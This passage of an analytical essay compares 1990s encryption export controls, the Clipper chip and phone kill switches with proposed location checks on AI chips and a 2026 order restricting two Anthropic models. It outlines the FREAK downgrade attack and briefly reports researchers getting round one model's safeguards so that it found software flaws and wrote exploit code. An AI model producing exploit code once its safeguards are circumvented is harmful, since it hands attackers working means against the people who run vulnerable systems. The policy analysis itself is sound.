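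Others credit the lawsuits. McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, reports that Bernstein's case and two similar ones were reputed to have forced the government to relax its controls. The dates partly support this. The administration promised its biggest relaxation in September 1999, four months after losing in the Ninth Circuit and while that ruling still stood. Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail his case. If they were right, the government feared losing. But the government had begun to loosen the rules in 1996, before any court had struck them down, so the courts were probably not the only pressure.

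Officials also came to see weak encryption as a danger to the United States, because criminals and foreign spies could exploit it as easily as the NSA could. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat* says that the benefits of strong encryption for internet security, as well as for the economy and civil liberties, persuaded policymakers. EFF's machine made it harder to offer 56-bit keys as a compromise, since a small charity could now break them.

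The two main parts of the January 2000 rule probably had different causes. The freedom to export mass-market software mostly benefited companies that sold finished products, which fits the explanations based on trade. The exception for source code gave professors and volunteer programmers much of what they had sued for, and it removed a restriction that copying had already made nearly impossible to enforce. A control on another technology might face one of these pressures without the other.

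### What the controls achieved, and what they left behind

The controls fell short of what the government wanted, but they were not a complete failure. Some of the best evidence comes from their opponents. Goldberg complained that the government was holding back strong encryption, and EFF wrote that developers could not deploy it widely in new software. The NSA wanted such a delay. Both opponents had a reason to stress the damage, but Netscape's export browser, which used 40-bit encryption, clearly reached a great many people. Netscape would probably not have maintained two editions if the controls had made no difference.

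It is harder to tell how much of the delay the controls caused. PGP was free and strong, yet most people never used it, partly because it was difficult to use. In a 1999 experiment, most of the twelve participants failed to send a properly signed and encrypted email within 90 minutes. Web encryption also spread slowly after the controls ended, and as late as 2015 most web pages loaded without it. The controls probably delayed strong encryption by several years in products that already had some encryption, and mattered less in products that had none. Outsiders can't judge what the NSA learned in those years, because the results are secret.

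Some of the harm appeared much later. The export rules had limited ordinary keys to 40 bits and keys for RSA, a method browsers use to agree on a secret key with a website, to 512 bits. RSA keys have to be much longer because an attacker breaks one by factoring a large number rather than by guessing. In 1999 researchers needed 292 computers, a Cray supercomputer and more than five months to break a 512-bit key. By 2015 it took about seven hours and roughly $100 in rented computing.

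In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft announced an attack they called FREAK. It worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a normal, strong connection.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to one for export-grade encryption.
3. The website's server, which still supports the old option, sends a 512-bit RSA key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
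5. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

The bug affected browsers on Apple, Android and Windows devices. More than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted would still supply an export-grade key, and one of the vulnerable sites belonged to the NSA.

Two months later an overlapping team described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, another method for agreeing on a secret key. This time the flaw was in the rules for setting up the connection, so even a browser without bugs could not detect the switch. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and most of those used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

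Neither discovery proved that criminals had stolen anything this way, and an attacker first had to control part of the network. Website owners could have switched off the export options at any time after January 2000, but many had left them on, often without knowing it, because old software might still need them. As a result, American shoppers and banks were still exposed in 2015 to a weakness that their government had required for foreigners.

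## Phone locks, the Clipper chip and controls built into AI chips

Some supporters of building controls into AI chips point out that millions of people carry phones they can find, lock or erase remotely. Nvidia rejected the comparison in its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that "find my phone" and remote wipe are optional software under the user's control, while a kill switch in a chip would be a flaw that the owner could not remove. Nvidia instead compared chip controls to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the buyer shouldn't be driving, and to the Clipper chip, a failed American scheme of the 1990s for giving the government access to encrypted phone calls.

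A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip. The regulator said American AI experts had "revealed that Nvidia's computing chips have location tracking" and a way to shut them down remotely, as quoted by Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The regulator gave no details. It also referred to a call by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, according to Fortune (2025), so the proposal alone gave Beijing a reason to question the product.

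### What the Chip Security Act would require

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act. Before it was introduced, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules on tracking, to show whether chips were where their licences allowed, and on a lock that would stop an unlicensed chip from starting up.

The bill that Foster and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 required the tracking but not the lock. It also required the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a critic of the bill, said these could include checking what a chip was computing, slowing it down or disabling it.

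The wording has since changed. An August 2025 text (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, requires "reliable verification" of whether a chip has reached a destination of concern illegally. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as an audit.

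The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign arm of a research non-profit, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which confines a device to a permitted area. The clause doesn't forbid such mechanisms, and a later law could still require them. It is still a good answer to the claim that this bill would impose a kill switch.

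Nvidia's statement therefore fails the first of the six tests if someone uses it against the bill, because its conclusion is about a different control. The statement never names the bill, and nearly all of its arguments concern switches that disable chips or secret ways into them.

The Action Fund says smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. That number is the middle of an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Such a wide range is an argument for better tracking, since nobody can say how serious the problem is.

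### How Clipper worked

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls, and AT&T built it into a device that plugged into an ordinary phone. Its 80-bit keys were far stronger than anything American companies could then easily export. The government could still listen because of key escrow, a scheme in which a third party holds copies of the keys:

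1. Each chip had its own permanent key. Two federal agencies each kept half of it, and neither half was any use alone.
2. When a call began, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result down the line, along with its serial number.
4. Police with legal authority to tap the line read the serial number and asked both agencies for their halves.
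5. The police joined the halves, recovered the temporary key and listened to the call.

The encryption algorithm was secret. Five outside specialists examined it at the government's invitation and found no weakness, but nobody else outside the government could check their finding until the NSA published the algorithm in 1998. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the escrow and still use the encryption.

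Private buyers didn't have to use Clipper, and few did. The government bought most of the phones that contained the chip. Foreign companies had little reason to want a phone whose encryption keys were held by the US government, and people who wanted privacy could use programs such as PGP. By 1996 officials had given up on the chip and were promoting other ways to recover keys.

Both sides of the argument over AI chips get some of this history wrong. Nvidia says that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. The flaw Blaze found let users keep the government from listening to their calls, but it did not give outsiders access. The Action Fund calls Clipper a "classified government program". The algorithm was classified, but the White House announced the program to the press. Neither mistake defeats the argument it was meant to support. Nvidia's underlying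 worry is that the scheme stored a great many keys in two places, so a thief who robbed both could have listened to any Clipper call.

The Action Fund lists three differences between Clipper and checks on a chip's location. The first is that a location check needs only a software update, whereas Clipper needed new hardware. But people didn't avoid Clipper for being hardware, and the March 2026 text allows hardware mechanisms anyway, so this difference matters less than it seems to. The third is that companies would run the checks openly and tell the government only about suspected diversion, which would reassure an American buyer more than a Chinese one.

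The second difference, that a location check cannot read the customer's data, is a blocking difference, at least for the security argument. Clipper was dangerous because someone other than the callers held the means to listen to them, and a location check gives nobody that ability. The other explanation for Clipper's failure, that foreigners distrust a product with an American government function inside, could still apply to chips. The Chinese regulator's complaint suggests that it does, though Beijing may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips.

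### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Most proposals for checking a chip's location without an inspector rely on timing:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

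The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A cautious inspector would allow 150 × *t* kilometres in case a smuggler used a radio link, because radio waves travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre.

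Slow equipment and roundabout cables can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre and 17 by radio. If a reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen.

It may not be in Singapore either, because many of Malaysia's data centres are just across the strait in Johor. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. The Action Fund's figure is about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A single server could confirm a location to within 80 kilometres only if the reply arrived within 0.8 milliseconds, so someone would have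 to put trusted servers near most of the world's large data centres.

A location check doesn't show what a chip is computing or who is using it. A Chinese company could rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia, and the chip would pass every check. But whoever collects the results learns how many advanced chips each customer has and roughly where they are. Foreign customers might reasonably consider that information sensitive, even though it includes none of their data.

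The check also can't stop a smuggler from disconnecting the chip from the internet. A disconnected chip doesn't reply, but neither does one that has broken down or one in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security, so somebody has to go and look. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped supplying a Singapore company, Megaspeed, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports him saying that the company had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of its equipment. Timed replies could have shown the inspectors which machines to ask about.

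A well-funded opponent might also extract the secret key from a chip and leave a small computer near the server to answer in the chip's place while the chip was used in China. Doing this would take considerable skill for each chip, which would probably deter a dealer moving a few servers more than it would deter a government.

### California's phone lock

American phone makers were not entirely free to leave out the features that Nvidia called optional. In August 2014 California passed a law, SB 962, requiring smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to have a lock that could make them useless to a thief. The lock had to survive a factory reset, and the owner had to be able to reverse it. Minnesota had passed a looser law three months earlier.

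The law left control of the lock with the phone's owner. Phones had to prompt owners to turn on the lock during setup, but owners could refuse or turn it off later. People often say the lock was on by default, though the law required only the prompt. Police who wanted to use the lock to cut off someone's service generally needed a court order.

Apple had introduced its own version, Activation Lock, in September 2013. New York's attorney general compared robberies in the six months before and after. Robberies of iPhones fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London, while robberies of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock yet, rose by 12% and 3% respectively. The Samsung figures make the evidence for the lock's effect much stronger, because a general decline in robbery would have affected both brands. From a national survey, Consumer Reports estimated that thieves took 3.1 million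 phones from Americans in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014.

All of these figures predate the California law taking effect, so they support the lock directly but the law only indirectly. However, legislators were already threatening to act, and in September 2014 Apple began turning the lock on for anyone who signed in to its online service.

So a government can require a remote lock in a mass-market device without ruining the product. In 2013 the American wireless companies' trade association warned that hackers could use a kill switch to disable the phones of whole groups, such as the military or the emergency services. No such attack is known, but hackers have misused the feature against individuals. In 2012 they talked their way into the journalist Mat Honan's Apple account and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. His password controlled only his own devices, so they could not use it to erase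 anyone else's.

Locks on phones and AI chips would need to be controlled by different parties. A phone's owner can control its lock because the thief is someone else. With smuggled chips, the company that bought them legally is often the one that sends them on, and it could unlock them if it controlled the lock. The seller or a government would have to control it instead, and then a hacker who stole one set of credentials might disable thousands of chips belonging to many customers.

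Supporters of the bill who cite the success of phone locks also have a problem, because a location check on its own doesn't lock anything. Phone thefts fell because a locked phone was worth much less to whoever bought it from the thief. A smuggled chip with only a location check would still train models as well in China as in Texas. The evidence from phones supports Foster's original plan for a chip that won't start without a licence, but the bill's defenders insist that it doesn't require such a chip.

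Locks have not ended phone theft. In October 2025, London's police said they had broken up a gang they suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. A locked phone still has parts worth selling, and a thief can sometimes trick the owner into unlocking it.

### The dealer's remote control

Some American car dealers do keep a remote control like the one in Nvidia's parking-brake comparison, which is meant to sound absurd. When they lend money to buyers with poor credit, they often fit a device that can stop the engine from starting if the buyer misses a payment. By 2014 about two million cars had one. The buyers usually agreed to it in the loan contract, though often because nobody else would lend to them.

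A real case at Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, supports Nvidia's argument better than its imaginary dealer does. In 2010, a former employee used a colleague's password to get into the dealership's system and disable more than 100 cars. The owners had done nothing wrong, and some of them missed work. Nvidia warns of this danger when it describes a single point of failure, and with AI chips the owners might be hospitals or banks.

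The 2015 attacks FREAK and Logjam would also have been better examples for Nvidia's argument than the Clipper chip. They exploited weaknesses left over from the old encryption export rules, putting ordinary Americans at risk long after the policy ended.

The parking-brake comparison therefore fits a kill switch, because the seller can stop the device with a control the owner can't remove. It doesn't apply to a control that only tells the seller roughly where a chip is, which is closer to what the bill's supporters want.

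A kill switch would also be less useful against smuggling than the comparison suggests. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that a shutdown command can't reach a chip whose owner has disconnected it from the internet. One of them suggested requiring the chip to receive regular encrypted permission to keep running. That would stop a smuggled chip kept offline in Shenzhen, but it would also stop a chip in a German hospital that lost its connection for too long.

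### Matching the comparisons to the proposals

People use the term "built-in controls" for functions that have little in common. The first three rows below are the source cases, and the other four are functions that someone has proposed for AI chips or that Commerce might study.

| | Who holds the control | Can the owner refuse it? | Does it read data? | Can it stop the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
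| Phone lock under California law | The owner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clipper chip | Two federal agencies | Only by not buying it | Yes | No |
| Car lender's starter lock | The lender | Only by refusing the loan | No | Yes |
| Timed location check | The exporter | No | No | No |
| Check on what a chip computes | The exporter or a government | No | Yes, at least in part | No |
| Lock on unlicensed chips at start-up | Whoever issues the permission | No | No | Yes |
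| Remote kill switch | The exporter or a government | No | No | Yes |

Checking what a chip computes is the proposal most like Clipper, because it would reveal something about the customer's private work to an outsider. The start-up lock and the kill switch are more like the lender's device. Technically, the start-up lock also resembles Apple's Activation Lock, since both keep a device from starting without permission. But a phone's owner gives that permission, while someone other than the owner would give it for a chip.

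None of the three source cases matches a location check. Tom's Hardware quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute offering another comparison: "Amazon can tell you where a package is at any given moment." But Amazon and its couriers have the package until they deliver it. The tracking ends at that point, and chip smuggling often begins after a lawful delivery.

The tracking devices on fishing boats are a better match. The European Union requires boats of 12 metres or more to carry a satellite device that reports their position to the authorities. The device doesn't read the skipper's messages and can't stop the engine. Some skippers switch it off to fish in prohibited waters, but the gap in the record gives inspectors a reason to meet the boat in port. Inspectors could use missing replies from chips in a similar way, but they would have less power to follow them up. European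 governments can fine a boat that flies a European flag, while the United States can't send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without permission, and its main threat is to withhold the next shipment of chips.

### What Nvidia has built since

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster says that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", and that they never put it in writing.

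Nvidia's own product makes Foster's account easy to believe. In 2025 the company developed software that data-centre operators could install to monitor their chips. The Decoder's "Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips" cites a Reuters report that the software could show which country a chip was in. When Tom's Hardware asked about the software, Nvidia described a tool for checking the "health and inventory" of a customer's chips and did not confirm that the tool could locate them.

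The tool is now called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia openly presents it as a way to catch smugglers. It uses server measurements and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is free, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

It has also become less optional. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect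 American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's reporters called the wider compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

In August 2025 Nvidia defended the phone features as "optional software features, controlled by the user". The Action Fund quotes this passage to support location checks but leaves out "optional", a word that mattered because the bill would make the checks compulsory. For one group of customers, Nvidia has since dropped the condition that such features be optional. The rest of its objection still stands, because Fleet Intelligence is software that customers can see and it doesn't disable anything.

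Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that declines. Voltgrid News reports that the tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest families of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The Action Fund mentions working prototypes of timed checks on the older H100, so the limit may come from what Nvidia has chosen to support.

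One early reaction suggests that tracking won't necessarily drive buyers away. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, said that if promising to use the tool would help customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it." He was more worried about delays and "vilifying an entire region". But he sells chips, and his customers may feel differently about reporting to an American regulator.

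The Chip Security Act would make this one company's sales condition a rule for every exporter of the covered chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Faisal.

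Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that every chip leaving the country should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to". Timed replies could show that a chip was not in Shenzhen, but it would sometimes take an inspector to establish whether it was in Singapore or neighbouring Johor.

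## Whether AI models can be restricted where encryption could not

On the afternoon of June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department about two AI models it had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Before midnight, it switched both off for every customer in the world. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Officials could not have had the encryption program PGP switched off worldwide in the 1990s, because people in many countries already had their own copies. Critics nevertheless said that the government was repeating the mistakes of the encryption controls.

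### The order of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

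Commerce's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. In principle, American citizens and lawful residents could have kept their access. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

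Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but an outside specialist who had read the report also thought that other advanced models would find the same flaws.

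On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

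### The comparison with the 1990s

The outside specialist was Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. Anthropic had asked for her opinion of Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she felt like printing T-shirts with the researchers' request on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back. Opponents of the encryption controls wore similar shirts in the 1990s, printed with a short encryption program.

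Moussouris argued that the order would not stop attackers, because they could use foreign and open-weight models, many of which would match Fable 5 within months. She also argued that it would hurt defenders, who use such models to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs. After the government lifted the order, she drew the parallel with encryption explicitly in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Browsers in the 1990s had weak encryption because the law treated strong encryption as a munition. She drew the lesson that "over-controlling dual-use technology only weakens your own side."

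She is right about the browsers, but she overstates the evidence when she writes that the old controls set off a "wildfire of global exploitation". FREAK and Logjam showed that attacks were possible but didn't show that they were common. The word "only" is also doubtful, since the NSA got some of the delay it wanted.

Moussouris worked on a closer precedent. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control lists. The members wanted to keep surveillance tools from repressive governments, but they defined the term so broadly that it also covered defensive security work. A researcher might have needed a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its product. Moussouris helped renegotiate the text, and the group eventually exempted defensive work.

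The June order had the same fault, because defenders and attackers make similar requests of a model and the order cut off both. This problem arises even if nobody copies anything. The remedy can also be milder than abandoning controls, since the Wassenaar countries kept theirs and added exemptions. The government took a step toward such exemptions on June 26, when it decided to readmit selected American users.

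### Copying a program and copying a model

In the 1990s, one skilled person could write a strong encryption program, and anyone who downloaded it could run it at home. Advanced AI models are made differently, and people who use hosted models don't get a copy.

| | PGP in the 1990s | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make an equivalent | A few skilled programmers | Companies with large data centres | Companies with large data centres |
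| Who has a copy | Anyone who downloaded it | The developer and a few cloud companies | Anyone who downloaded it |
| What the user needs | A home computer | An account | Several AI chips, for the best models |
| Could a government withdraw it after release? | No | Yes, within hours | No |

The best-known explanation of why the encryption controls failed does not apply to a hosted model. The letter of June 12 worked the same day because Anthropic had kept Fable 5's weights to itself. If it had published them on June 9, the letter would have achieved almost nothing.

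Open weights can be copied as easily as PGP, despite their size. A model with a trillion weights of four bits each makes a 500-gigabyte file, which takes a little over an hour to download at one gigabit a second. Volunteers printed PGP to get round a rule about disks. Printing this file would be hopeless, because at one character per weight and 5,000 characters per page it would fill 200 million pages, but nobody would need to print it unless a government could stop the download.

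Hosting does not prevent all copying. A thief could break into the developer's computers and steal the weights. A competitor can also use distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Moussouris thinks Chinese developers have made faster progress partly through distillation. But distillation is slower and less complete than copying a file, and the developer can watch for it and close the accounts involved.

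The June order ended quickly after security professionals signed an open letter to the commerce secretary, a customer sued, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and made promises about future models. The model had not leaked. Commercial demand had also helped end the encryption controls. A government can therefore face strong pressure to drop a control on a hosted model even when the control works as intended.

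Some companies responded by praising open weights. In an open letter in August, Microsoft (2026) argued that open-weight models give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". One example came in June, when customers running an open-weight model on their own machines lost nothing. The letter also compares open weights to earlier software, which gave American engineers a shared foundation of knowledge. This comparison is weaker, because programmers can learn how a program works by reading its source code, while someone who downloads weights gets billions of numbers. They can run and modify the model without learning much about why it behaves as it does.

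### What a delay of months is worth

A control on one company's hosted model stops being effective once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for cybersecurity alone at six to seven months.

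Epoch AI's figure is more relevant because the June order concerned the ability to find and exploit software flaws. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Fable 5's June capabilities in December 2026 or January 2027. That supports Moussouris's forecast of "within months", but it also means attackers who depended on open-weight models had no equivalent in June. Anthropic's tests show only that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, without Fable's safeguards, is better at this work than any other model.

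Both gaps depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights, which they could stop doing at any time. Raschka's figure leaves out models that American companies have built but not released, so the gap between open weights and the best models in existence is longer than three months.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose defenders get a model first and use it to fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months. If attackers get an equivalent model *L* months later, the share of the original flaws that remains is 2^(−*L*/*h*). The repair rates below are invented, but they show how much this share depends on the speed of repair.

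| Head start | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% left | 84% left |
| 6.5 months | 22% left | 69% left |

A browser maker that updates its users' software automatically might manage the faster rate, but a hospital with old equipment might not manage even the slower one and would still have most of its flaws when the head start ended. Giving defenders the model a month before everyone else would reduce the remaining flaws by about a fifth at the faster rate and by only 6% at the slower one.

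By this measure, the June order achieved little. It lasted 19 days, and for most of that time it kept the model from defenders too, so they gained no head start. Anthropic used the gap better by giving its Glasswing partners a less restricted model than the public had. A government that wanted to use the delay well would copy that arrangement, giving trusted defenders access first and others later.

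The encryption controls delayed strong encryption in some products by years, and the NSA benefited from the delay without anyone having to repair anything. A control on a model creates a shorter delay, and most of its value is lost if defenders are slow to make repairs.

### Whom the technology protects

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals can use it to hide, but it doesn't help them break into a bank. When the government kept strong encryption out of browsers, most of the people who lost protection were innocent, so the phrase "weakens your own side" fairly describes the effect.

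A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, repaired two critical flaws. The Hacker News reported that researchers at OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif had found them, and The Next Web reported that the researchers had used models from OpenAI and Google. The maintainers planned to announce the flaws on October 22, but details leaked on October 20 and they published the fixes on October 21. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

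This discovery is good evidence for Moussouris's view that defenders need capable models. The flaws already existed, and an attacker with a similar model could have found them and kept them secret. The discovery is weaker evidence against restricting models, because the researchers used models from companies that can choose their customers. A rule limiting access to known security researchers would probably not have prevented it.

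Leaks of this kind happened before AI. The PHP case reminded Moussouris of a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system in 2008, when details also got out before he meant to publish them. In October, people worried that attackers with AI might need only hours to exploit a leak, while website owners still had to install the fix themselves.

Weaknesses in encryption itself are harder to repair. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they did not publicly name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Britain's cybersecurity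 agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

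The NSA's position has partly reversed since the 1990s, though its request may recall that period. The agency used to want weak encryption to stay in use abroad, but on December 2 it urged the most sensitive American networks to move faster to stronger standards. It may still want to be first to know how to break the old algorithms, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the request.

Goldwasser's argument depends on how soon others would make the same discovery. Two companies made theirs separately at about the same time, which suggests that others will follow. But both used models that nobody else can download, so the gap between these models and open-weight ones may give defenders some months. That may not be enough, because companies replacing an encryption algorithm have to change every program and device that uses it, while a website owner can install a PHP fix in minutes.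 Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own replacement of the algorithm but still expect it to take until the first half of 2027. Replacing the algorithm also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decode later.

Publishing a weakness does much less harm when nobody relies on the algorithm. In July 2026, one researcher and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a signature algorithm that was a candidate for a new standard and was not yet in use. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. Anthropic published the result, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. A government ban on all AI research into code-breaking would have blocked this work, and HAWK might have become a standard.

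### Whether an answer is an export

The government can withdraw a hosted model quickly in practice, but it is less clear that export law allows it to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one as broad as the Anthropic directive. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the department had stretched laws on transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model.

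*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, identifies the word "release" as the difficulty. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat that as an export to the foreigner's home country. But a customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau wrote that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release.

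Commerce could answer that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities, so access amounts to release. The essay replies that the same rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a program's object code, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code is not a controlled release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why distillation should make giving an answer one. This is a good analogy because both cases depend on the same legal term and involve the same risk that someone will laboriously extract what was not shared.

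No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Questions from Congress did not settle it either. In a June 18 letter, House members asked whether Commerce planned similar orders for other developers and whether it would consult the public first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

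The legal position of weights is nearly the opposite. Giving someone the file probably is a release of technology, but the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model therefore has to act before the developer publishes it, for legal as well as practical reasons, and an order not to publish raises free speech issues.

### Whether weights are speech

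In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led a comment to the Commerce Department on open-weight models. They warned that export controls on publishing weights might breach the First Amendment and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". They relied on cases including Bernstein's and Junger's, in which judges held that source code is speech.

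Rozenshtein replied that the reasoning behind those rulings doesn't apply to model weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but even an expert can't read a list of several billion numbers, and the main use of weights is to make a computer do something. He also quoted the law professor Orin Kerr's objection to the reasoning in Junger's case. Kerr argued that a padlock isn't speech, even if handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works. Otherwise, robbing a bank to teach someone how to do it would also be protected speech.

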